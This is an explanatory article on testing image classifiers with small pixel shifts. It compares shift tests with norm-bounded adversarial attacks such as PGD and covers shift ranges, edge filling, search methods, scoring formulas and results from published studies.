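# Small Image Shifts as a Robustness Test for Classifiers, and Their Relation to Adversarial Robustness

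## What is a small image shift, and how does it differ from a norm-bounded attack?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from many labelled examples. Researchers usually judge them by test accuracy, the share of pictures not used in training that they label correctly. Modas (2022) explains in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that test accuracy normally rests on the assumption that test and training pictures come from the same distribution, and that performance falls significantly when conditions differ even slightly from those of training. A classifier is robust to a change if it still answers correctly after the change.

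A small image shift moves the whole picture sideways by a few pixels, while a norm-bounded attack adds a faint pattern that an attacker has computed to cause an error. People barely notice either change, but the two are small in different senses, so researchers need experiments and theorems to find out whether a classifier that withstands one also withstands the other.

### Changed test pictures and robust accuracy

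Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distinguish altered test pictures whose true label is still one of the classifier's classes from pictures that belong to none of them. For the first kind, they took MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and rotated the digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. For the second, they showed the classifier pictures from a different collection, Not-MNIST. A 7 that has moved to the right is still a 7, so accuracy can still be measured. A picture outside all the classes has no right answer, so the most one can ask of the classifier is low confidence. The first kind are perturbed inputs; "out-of-distribution" often means only the second kind, though some authors use it for both. Ovadia and colleagues also use the term "dataset shift", which is much broader than the shift of an image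 because it includes changes such as blur and noise.

One way to score a classifier on perturbed inputs is to average its results over them, as is usual with common corruptions such as blur or snow. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C for this purpose. ImageNet-C applies 75 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its companion, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which an image changes gradually. One of its ten kinds of change is translation, which is another word for an image shift.

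The other way is to take the worst case. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark and leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set. The set should contain only changes that leave the true label intact, since otherwise correct answers would be counted as errors. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the same definition to shifts, counting a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly at every position on a grid of up to six pixels in each direction.

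Robust accuracy is therefore always accuracy with respect to some set. Shifts form one such set, and changes below a size limit form another.

### Shifts in pixels and as a fraction of the width

Write x(u, v) for the brightness of a picture at column u and row v. Shifting the picture k pixels to the right gives a new picture x′ with

x′(u, v) = x(u − k, v).

Each column takes over the content of the column k places to its left. The first k columns have no such column, so the formula needs a rule for filling them, and this rule differs between studies. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) fills the gap with black pixels. In a cyclic shift, columns that leave one side re-enter on the other. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) defines this for a single row of pixels (x₁, …, xₙ), which after a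 cyclic shift by s places becomes (xₛ₊₁, …, xₙ, x₁, …, xₛ). Cyclic shifts are convenient for proofs because they preserve every pixel value, but cameras don't produce them.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, use a crop shift instead. They resize a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 window, and move the window. Moving it one pixel to the right removes the leftmost column, adds a new column from the photograph on the right, and shifts everything else one pixel to the left. Turning a camera by a small angle has much the same effect.

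Pixel counts are hard to compare across datasets with different resolutions, so it helps to use the shift fraction, which is the size of the shift divided by the width of the image. Engstrom and colleagues allowed shifts of roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, which came to 3 pixels on MNIST, 3 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 24 on ImageNet. Shifman and Weiss start from a single pixel. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) includes much larger shifts, rolling MNIST digits to the right by up to 14 pixels, at which point the digit splits across the edge.

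| Study | Images | Shift (pixels) | Image width (pixels) | Shift fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifman and Weiss | ImageNet | 1 | 224 | 0.45% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ImageNet | 24 | 299 | 8.0% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | MNIST | 3 | 28 | 10.7% |
| *Empirical Frequentist Coverage* | MNIST | 14 | 28 | 50% |

The two ImageNet settings differ by a factor of eighteen, so a result from one cannot be assumed to hold in the other. The pixel count also matters alongside the fraction of the image width. The fraction measures how far the object appears to move, but a network works on a grid of pixels, and one pixel is the smallest whole step on that grid whether it makes up 0.45% of the width or, as on MNIST, 3.6%.

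### Norms, epsilon and the search for harmful changes

The second set comes from research on adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Most researchers define "slightly" with a norm, a single number for the size of the difference between two pictures. Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and d₁, …, dₙ are the changes to the individual values, with one value per pixel in a grey picture and three in a colour picture.

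- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |dᵢ|.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²).

Epsilon is the limit on the norm of the change to an image. An l-infinity limit lets every value in the image change, as long as none changes by more than epsilon. An l2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels more. The customary limits have hardly changed in years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 models from RobustBench, still uses l-infinity limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an l2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range.

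Such a limit allows too many possible changes to try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for these sets even for single-layer networks, so it is impractical for large ones. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for one harmful change. A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, so the resulting score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

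The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works on the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The search begins at the original picture or at a random point within the limit. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every value by a small amount α in the harmful direction. Any value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original goes back to the limit. For the l-infinity norm the step is

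xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇L(xᵗ, y) ),

where y is the correct label, L the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π the return to the allowed set. (The search climbs the loss; the "descent" in the name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a reason to trust it. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This does not exclude a worse perturbation in some isolated spot, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that methods of this type would rarely find one.

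Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replace this with a problem in two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, where S is the set of allowed perturbations, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures and then updates the network on the perturbed versions. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% at 8/255, under a stronger set of attacks, and 93.6% on unperturbed pictures. Bunzel finds that adversarially trained networks are on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed pictures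 than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the dataset and norm.

The set S in the two-layer formula can be a set of shifts instead of small-norm changes, so the term "adversarially trained" is ambiguous unless we specify which changes the model was trained against. "Robustness" is ambiguous in the same way. Shifman and Weiss use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to the worst shift, which doesn't involve a norm.

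### One shift, measured in both norms

A 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image has a black (0) left half and a white (1) right half. If we shift it one pixel to the right and fill the gap on the left by repeating the black edge column, column 17 changes from white to black and every other column stays the same.

So the shift changes 32 pixels by 1 each. The l-infinity distance between the two pictures is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. The l2 distance is √32, or about 5.7, more than eleven times the usual limit of 0.5. In a colour version, 96 values change and the l2 distance rises to about 9.8. A person who saw the two pictures one after the other would have trouble telling them apart.

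The sharp edge makes this an extreme case, but a one-pixel shift can exceed the limit even without one. When the outermost column is repeated to fill the gap, the l-infinity distance of the shift is the largest difference between two horizontal neighbours anywhere in the picture. Suppose the edge is replaced with the most gradual transition possible, an even ramp from black in the first column to white in the last. Neighbours then differ by 1/31, or 0.032, which is just over the limit of 8/255, or 0.031. Only a picture with almost no horizontal contrast, such as a patch of clear sky, stays within the limit when shifted. An ordinary photograph exceeds it because it contains outlines.

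Conversely, very few small-norm changes are shifts. Brightening one pixel of the half-black picture by 8/255 stays well within both limits, but no shift of the original produces the same result. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) counts 49 possible positions for a feature that can move by up to three pixels both horizontally and vertically. In a greyscale 32 by 32 picture of middling brightness, a limit of 8/255 allows 17 values for each of the 1,024 pixels, or about 10 to the power of 1,260 pictures. An attacker can try all 49 shifts, but needs PGD to search the norm-bounded set.

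The set of small shifts and the set of changes within 8/255 therefore hardly overlap, apart from the unchanged picture and a few very flat ones, and neither set contains the other. A classifier could in principle classify every picture correctly under any change within 8/255 and still fail on a one-pixel shift of every photograph. The reverse is also possible.

Researchers recognised early that distance in norm does not match human perception, but they disagree about how large the mismatch is. Engstrom and colleagues accept that two images close in norm look alike, and object only that many images that look alike are far apart in norm. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) goes further, arguing that closeness in norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for looking similar, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that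 a small-norm change can greatly alter what a person sees. Switching to another p-norm does not help. A behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that neither p-norms nor several alternative measures fit human judgements of small changes. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also argues that the usual limit of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because simple detection programs pick out the altered images almost every time. Measured the same way, shifting a sharp edge by one pixel produces a change about 32 times larger than that limit.

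### Two meanings of "tracking"

If neither set contains the other, we cannot determine by logic alone whether shift robustness tracks robustness to norm-bounded attacks. It is also unclear what "tracks" should mean.

The claim that robustness to small shifts is related to robustness to norm-bounded attacks could mean that classifiers that score well on one test tend to score well on the other. This would help someone comparing many classifiers, since a shift test takes much less compute than a thorough norm-bounded attack. The claim could also mean that a change in training that raises a given classifier's score on one test raises its score on the other too. An engineer needs to know whether this is true before relying on one remedy for both weaknesses.

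Shift robustness and norm-bounded robustness can correlate across classifiers even if training for one does not improve the other, and the reverse is also possible. For example, if each of ten classifiers is larger and trained on more data than the last, both scores might rise together and correlate almost perfectly, yet adversarial training against l-infinity changes might not improve the shift score of any of the ten. Conversely, training on shifted pictures might add two points of norm-bounded robustness to every classifier, but if differences in architecture change that score by thirty points, a ranking of the classifiers would not reveal the gain.

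Ordinary accuracy complicates both interpretations. An unmodified image that the classifier gets wrong counts as an error on both tests, so higher ordinary accuracy alone can raise both scores. Adversarial training can lower the shift score by lowering ordinary accuracy, even when the classifier has become no more sensitive to shifts.

Published claims about how the two kinds of robustness are related do not all mean the same thing. Engstrom and colleagues call them "largely orthogonal" based on networks with and without l-infinity training, so their evidence is about training. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that adversarial robustness is independent of robustness to common perturbations, a broad group that includes translations, blur, noise and loss of contrast. Singla and colleagues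 argue that insensitivity to cyclic shifts can itself make a network easier to attack. They support this partly by making one type of network less shift-invariant and attacking it again. They also compare different architectures, such as ResNet and AlexNet, but this evidence is weaker because those networks differ in much besides their response to shifts.

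## How is a shift test run and scored?

To run a shift test, a researcher shows a trained classifier the same labelled picture at several positions, records the label it returns each time, and combines the results for many pictures into a score. The researcher must choose which positions to allow, what fills the gap at the edge, how thoroughly to search for a harmful position, and how to count the errors. These choices can affect the score more than the network does. For example, one of the networks below scores 62.7% or 2.8% on the same pictures, depending only on the search.

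### Which shifts to allow

The test gets harder as the range of shifts widens. Shifman and Weiss moved their crop window by 1, 3, 5 and 9 pixels. With ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, 86.45% of the pictures kept their label under all the 1-pixel shifts, but only 69.78% did under the 9-pixel shifts.

Direction matters mainly because it multiplies the number of positions. Horizontal shifts of up to k whole pixels give 2k + 1 positions, including the original, and adding vertical shifts gives (2k + 1)². That is 7 or 49 positions for k = 3, and 49 or 2,401 for k = 24. Some tests use a single direction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved a crop window one pixel diagonally.

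Shifts need not be whole numbers of pixels. If a picture moves by k + f pixels, where f is a fraction between 0 and 1, the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, and software has to estimate the brightness there. Linear interpolation takes a weighted average of the two nearest columns:

x′(u, v) = (1 − f) · x(u − k, v) + f · x(u − k − 1, v).

If the image also moves vertically, the same averaging is applied to rows, which makes the interpolation bilinear. At f = 0.5 each new column is the unweighted average of two old ones, so the image becomes blurrier. A pattern of alternating black and white columns keeps its full contrast after a one-pixel shift but turns uniformly grey after a half-pixel shift. If a classifier then fails, the blur may be the cause.

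The best-known shift test, by Engstrom and colleagues, tried five equally spaced values horizontally and five vertically. On CIFAR-10, where they allowed shifts of up to 3 pixels, the values are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, so 16 of the 25 combinations include a half-pixel shift and need interpolation. On ImageNet, the values are −24, −12, 0, 12 and 24, and none needs interpolation. *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.spatial*, part of the public Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, instead cuts fractional shifts down to whole pixels, so 1.5 becomes 1.

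Resizing can also change the size of a shift. In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) added borders to CIFAR pictures to make them 48 pixels wide and then enlarged them to 224, so a shift of one original pixel became about 4.7 pixels at the network's input.

### What fills the vacated edge

A classifier's score on a shift test depends partly on whether it was trained on the same kind of edge. Shifting or rotating a picture leaves a gap at the edge, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black pixels in their main experiments. They also tried reflection, which fills the gap with a mirror image of the content next to it. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on randomly shifted and rotated pictures with black edges. Its accuracy under the worst shift and rotation was 59.87% on pictures with black edges and 40.55% on pictures with reflected ones. A network trained with reflected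 edges scored 53.95% on reflected edges and 41.46% on black ones. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 56.95% on black edges and 52.60% on reflected ones, close to the better result in each case.

Cyclic shifts leave no gap to fill. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, used them for CIFAR-10 and made the network's filters wrap around the edge in the same way, so any change in the output must come from the network. For ImageNet, Zhang used crop shifts, which are closer to how people normally train and test on that dataset. Results for cyclic shifts don't necessarily hold for crop shifts. Shifman and Weiss found that a network built to ignore cyclic shifts could still change its answer after a one-pixel crop shift.

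A crop shift brings in real content, but the size of the photograph limits how far the crop can move. A centred 224-pixel window in a 256-pixel photograph has 16 spare pixels on each side. Testing shifts of up to 22 pixels in both directions requires a photograph at least 268 pixels wide. Large crop shifts can also cut off the object, in which case a change in the classifier's answer may be justified. To avoid this, Shifman and Weiss used only pictures in which the object stays fully visible in every crop.

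Another way to keep the whole picture in view is to place it on a larger canvas and move it there. Azulay and Weiss did this with networks already trained on ordinary photographs. They shrank each picture until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at random in a black 224-pixel frame, and moved it by one pixel. They compared the result with a one-pixel crop shift on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For three networks distributed with the PyTorch software, the crop shift changed the predicted label for 6.1 to 6.8% of pictures, while the shift inside the black frame changed it for 18 to 20%. The rates differed for two networks from another package, Keras, but the shift inside the black frame still changed the label at least twice as often as the crop shift.

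Besides the edge, these two tests differ in the relative size of the shift, since one pixel is 1% of the shrunken picture's shorter side but only 0.45% of the width of a 224-pixel crop. The networks had also never trained on small pictures in black frames. Gunasekar objects to this second difference in particular, because errors may come from the unfamiliar frame as well as from the movement. Azulay and Weiss anticipated this objection and reply that a fully invariant classifier would give the same answer to any pattern and its shifted copy, even if it had never seen such a pattern. That is a fair defence of their conclusion that the networks lack full invariance, but it doesn't show how often the networks fail on the pictures they normally receive. Gunasekar's own design measures this better because it adds 8 pixels of the dataset's average colour to every side of each CIFAR picture, in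 both training and testing, so the picture can move 8 pixels in any direction without losing content or looking unfamiliar.

Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas to check whether their results came from content lost at the edge, and they retrained their networks on these padded pictures. The published code for the experiments, MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, has annotated settings that put the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture on a 64-pixel canvas. The results below are for shifts alone, without rotation.

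| Standard network | Unshifted accuracy, cropped | Worst of 25 shifts, cropped | Unshifted accuracy, black canvas | Worst of 25 shifts, black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 66.2% | 91.8% | 83.4% |

The canvas made the ImageNet result much worse and the CIFAR-10 result much better. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that cropping does not explain the loss of accuracy. This holds for ImageNet and for their harder CIFAR-10 test with rotations, where accuracy stayed below 7% on the canvas. It is less certain for shifts alone on CIFAR-10, where the canvas removed about two thirds of the loss. The effect of the canvas also depends on training, since a CIFAR-10 network trained without random crops, and so without small random shifts, gained only two points from it. Each network was retrained for the canvas, so the table cannot separate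 the effect of retraining from the effect of changing the image edges. It does show that cropped and canvas scores should not be compared as if they came from the same test.

### How to search for the worst shift

For a worst-case score, the researcher must check whether any allowed position produces an error. Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of searching for such errors. They combined shifts with rotations of up to 30 degrees, so each candidate had a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle.

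- A random test picks one candidate.
- Worst-of-k picks k candidates at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10.
- A grid search tries every combination of a fixed list of values. With five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, that makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 candidates.
- A gradient search starts from a random candidate and repeatedly adjusts the three numbers in the direction that raises the loss. It resembles PGD, but moves through shifts and angles instead of pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues gave it 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range.

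Gradient search requires access to the network's internals, while the other methods need only its outputs. The table shows the accuracy of standard networks under each search.

| Search | Effort per picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified picture | 1 picture | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random | 1 candidate | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient | 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
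| Worst-of-10 | 10 candidates | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 775 candidates | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as trying one random candidate. Gradient search alone would have put the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 62.7%, but the grid search shows that it is at most 2.8%. These figures include rotations, which cause most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. With shifts alone, accuracy under the grid search is 66.2%.

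Engstrom and colleagues attribute the weakness of gradient search to the shape of the loss. They plotted the loss against horizontal shift and rotation angle for a few random images from each dataset. The plots have many local maxima, where the loss is higher than at all neighbouring points but may be far below its overall maximum. Gradient search stops at a nearby maximum, even if the classifier is still correct there and fails only a few pixels away. On MNIST the plots have fewer local maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction.

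PGD also encounters local maxima when it changes individual pixels, but Mądry and colleagues found that these tend to be similarly high, so it matters little which one the search reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that local maxima are a worse problem for shifts because there are so few dimensions. With only three numbers to adjust, a search has few ways to get past a low maximum. However, having so few numbers also makes it practical to try many candidates directly.

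A short calculation shows when random sampling works. If a share p of the candidates fools the classifier on a given picture, then k independent draws find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 20% and k = 10, this probability is 89%. If only one of the 775 grid candidates fools the classifier, ten random draws from the grid find it just 1.3% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues report that most pictures have only a small number of harmful candidates, while a significant fraction are misclassified under 20% or more of all candidates. Worst-of-10 finds a failure for most pictures in the latter group but misses many of those with few harmful candidates, which fits its position between random and grid search.

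Even the grid gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the classifier may fail between grid points. On CIFAR-10 the 25 shifts include 9 of the 49 whole-pixel positions. On ImageNet they include 25 of 2,401, or about 1%, and neighbouring grid values are 12 pixels apart. The grid may also miss failures that follow a regular pattern. Zhang describes networks that respond identically to shifts by multiples of a certain number of pixels but may respond differently to shifts in between. If that number is 2 or 4, all five ImageNet values are multiples of it, so the grid would find no failures.

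This uncertainty is largely avoidable for shifts without rotation. On a picture 224 pixels wide, whole-pixel shifts of up to 22 pixels left or right (9.8% of the width) allow 45 positions. A researcher can try them all and get the exact worst-case accuracy for that set, while testing about a seventeenth as many candidates as the 775-candidate grid. Adding vertical shifts of the same size makes 2,025 positions, which is still feasible for a sample of pictures.

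### Turning the answers into a score

Suppose there are N pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and M allowed shifts, one of which is the zero shift that leaves the picture where it is. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a picture x, and Tₛx for that picture after shift s. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The main scores are then:

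- **Average-case shift accuracy** = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₛ 1{f(Tₛxᵢ) = yᵢ}
- **Worst-case shift accuracy** = (1/N) Σᵢ minₛ 1{f(Tₛxᵢ) = yᵢ}
- **Consistency** = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₛ 1{f(Tₛxᵢ) = f(xᵢ)}
- **Worst-case stability** = (1/N) Σᵢ minₛ 1{f(Tₛxᵢ) = f(xᵢ)}
- **Retention** = worst-case shift accuracy / accuracy on unshifted pictures

The minimum over s is 1 only if the statement is true for every allowed shift, so a single failure makes a picture's contribution 0. Consistency and worst-case stability compare the classifier's predictions with each other, so researchers can compute them on pictures without labels. The zero shift always agrees with itself, so it adds 1/M to consistency, which is noticeable when M is small. Some studies leave out the zero shift.

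Published names for these scores vary. Shifman and Weiss use "adversarial robustness" for worst-case stability, which doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right. Azulay and Weiss report the probability that the label changes, which is one minus consistency. Zhang uses "consistency" for the probability that two random shifts of the same picture get the same label. If a picture gets its original label at four of five positions and some other label at the fifth, its ordinary consistency is 80%. Zhang's version is lower, at 68%, because two independently drawn positions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2².

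The flip rate of ImageNet-P differs again, because it compares neighbouring positions. In each translation sequence of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, a picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time, and each sequence has more than 30 frames. For m sequences of n frames, with xᵢ,ⱼ as frame j of sequence i, the flip probability is

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ₌₂ⁿ 1{f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)}.

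The flip rate is a classifier's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. A flip rate of 50% means half as many label changes as AlexNet, but it doesn't show how many that is. Flip probability compares neighbouring frames, so slow and rapid changes score very differently. Over 31 frames, a classifier that switches from "dog" to "wolf" once, halfway through, has a flip probability of 1/30, or 3.3%. A classifier that alternates between the two labels at every frame has a flip probability of 100%, although both classifiers answer "wolf" about half the time.

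All these scores also depend on what counts as a changed output. A label may change because two classes were almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured the average change in the probability of the class the network had ranked first. Shifman and Weiss also used the network's internal description of each picture to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed the match. For ResNet-50, the label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 86.45% of pictures, but the match stayed the same for only 46.33%.

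### An example with 100 pictures

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 100 pictures, each at five positions: two pixels left, one pixel left, unshifted, one pixel right and two pixels right. The classifier labels 90 of the pictures correctly when unshifted. It labels 60 of those correctly at every position and mislabels the other 30 at exactly one. It mislabels the remaining ten pictures at all five positions.

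Of the 500 answers, 60 × 5 + 30 × 4 = 420 are correct, so average-case accuracy is 84%. Only 60 pictures are correct at all five positions, so worst-case accuracy is 60%. Each of the 30 fragile pictures counts as one wrong answer out of five in the average, but as a complete failure in the worst case. Retention is 60/90, or about 67%.

Testing one random position per picture gives an expected accuracy of 84%, while a search that finds every failure gives 60%. An incomplete search would give a figure between these two. With two independent draws per picture, for example, the researcher catches each fragile picture with probability 36%, and the expected accuracy is 79.2%.

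Consistency and stability also depend on whether the ten pictures that are always misclassified keep the same wrong label throughout or get a different one at each position.

| Score | Ten pictures keep one wrong label | Ten pictures get five different wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case shift accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Worst-case shift accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Retention | 67% | 67% |
| Consistency | 94% | 86% |
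| Worst-case stability | 70% | 60% |

A classifier can therefore be consistently wrong. In the extreme case, a program that answers "cat" to every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set has 100% consistency, worst-case stability and retention, but only 10% accuracy, because a tenth of the pictures show cats. Retention is calculated from accuracy but doesn't reveal the problem, because it divides one low accuracy by another.

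A classifier can be more stable under shifts than another and still be less accurate under the worst shift. A classifier labels a picture correctly at every position exactly when it labels the unshifted picture correctly and no shift changes that label. Worst-case accuracy therefore can't exceed unshifted accuracy or fall below unshifted accuracy plus worst-case stability minus 100%. Shifman and Weiss compared DINOv2, a large pretrained model, with AFC, a network designed to resist shifts. For one-pixel shifts, AFC had higher worst-case stability (97.28% against 93.45%) but lower unshifted accuracy (74.91% against 84.11%). If each model's two figures come from the same pictures, AFC's worst-case accuracy is at most 74.91%, while DINOv2's is at least 77.56%.

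### What a report of a shift test must state

The name of a standard tool is not enough to identify a test, because the limits and image size can vary. The documentation page *Decision-based attacks* for Foolbox, a public attack library, describes a spatial attack based on the code of Engstrom and colleagues. Its default limits are shifts of 5 pixels and rotations of 5 degrees, while Engstrom and colleagues use 3 pixels and 30 degrees for CIFAR-10. A 5-pixel shift is 15.6% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but 2.2% of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet crop.

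A reader who wants to repeat a shift test or compare it with another needs to know:

- the range of shifts in pixels, the image width, the directions, and whether the shift comes before or after resizing
- whether the shifts are whole or fractional and, if fractional, the method of interpolation
- what fills the edge, whether the classifier trained with the same kind of edge, and whether the object stays in view
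- whether the test includes rotations or other changes
- how the search works and how many positions it tries per picture
- the formula for each score, whether it includes the zero shift, and the accuracy on unshifted pictures

Most of this fits in a sentence or two, as in this example: "We resized photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, shifted a 224-pixel crop window horizontally by every whole number of pixels from −16 to 16, and kept only photographs in which the object stays in view. We count a photograph as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly at all 33 positions, and we also report the classifier's accuracy at the central position."

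## How much accuracy do classifiers lose under small shifts?

A standard ImageNet network loses less than 3 percentage points of accuracy when each image moves by a random amount of up to 8% of its width, but more than 15 points when a search picks the worst of 25 such shifts for each image. Accuracy also falls more under worst-case shifts than random ones in nearly every test below, including those of the newest models. Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses, sometimes in the opposite direction from what one would expect.

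### Shifts without rotations

Engstrom and colleagues tested shifts without rotations on networks trained in different ways. Their standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops, which slightly vary the positions of objects. They also trained networks without the crops. For "random augmentation" they applied a random shift and rotation to every training picture, and for "worst-of-10" they drew ten such changes for each picture and trained on the one with the highest loss.

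| Images | Training | Unshifted accuracy | Random shift | Worst of 25 shifts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 98.6% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 88.5% | 66.2% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | No random crops | 90.3% | 82.0% | 46.1% | 51.0% |
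| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 91.8% | 79.0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 73.2% | 60.4% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet | No random crops | 70.8% | 66.8% | 45.2% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 70.3% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 61.2% | 80.4% |

Much of classifiers' robustness to small shifts comes from training with random crops. Without them, worst-case accuracy falls by another 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, and only a small part of that drop comes from lower accuracy on unshifted images.

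Random augmentation helps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but lowers worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 60.4% to 45.7%. The augmented ImageNet network is also more accurate on randomly shifted pictures (70.3%) than on unshifted ones (66.0%), probably because it adapted to tilted pictures with black edges at the expense of ordinary ones. On the black canvas, however, the augmented network has a higher worst-case accuracy (45.3%) than the standard network (28.0%) or the one trained without crops (8.9%).

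Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as standard training. It raises worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 31.4% to 52.8% when the test includes rotations. For shifts alone, the gain is less than one point on ImageNet and 17 points on CIFAR-10.

### Different architectures on shifted test sets

All of these networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. Vision transformers and image MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) have less built-in structure for handling position. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns how to combine them, and an image MLP also works on patches but uses simpler layers. Gunasekar compared the three designs by training a convolutional ResNet-18, a transformer called CaiT and an MLP called ResMLP from scratch on small datasets, so that a huge training set could not make up for the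 differences in design.

The padded CIFAR pictures described earlier can move up to 8 pixels in any direction, which gives 17 × 17 = 289 positions. Gunasekar shifted the entire test set to each position in turn and measured accuracy there.

Without augmentation, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.85% on centred CIFAR-10 images to 81.82% at the worst position. Part of this loss came from batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages collected during training. With group normalisation, which computes its averages from the current image alone, accuracy fell from 91.48% to 87.97%. The transformer and the MLP started lower, at 77.6% and 80.0%, and fell much further, by 30 to 50% at worst according to Gunasekar. A shift of one or two pixels was enough to cause a large loss.

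Very mild augmentation nearly removed the accuracy loss for the convolutional network. Gunasekar trained the group-normalised ResNet-18 with random mirror images and random crops of up to 4 pixels. Its accuracy stayed between 95.63% and 95.96% at all 289 positions, even though the test shifts were up to twice as large as any in training. Crops of a single pixel worked almost as well. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-pixel images, 4-pixel crops were enough for shifts of up to 16 pixels.

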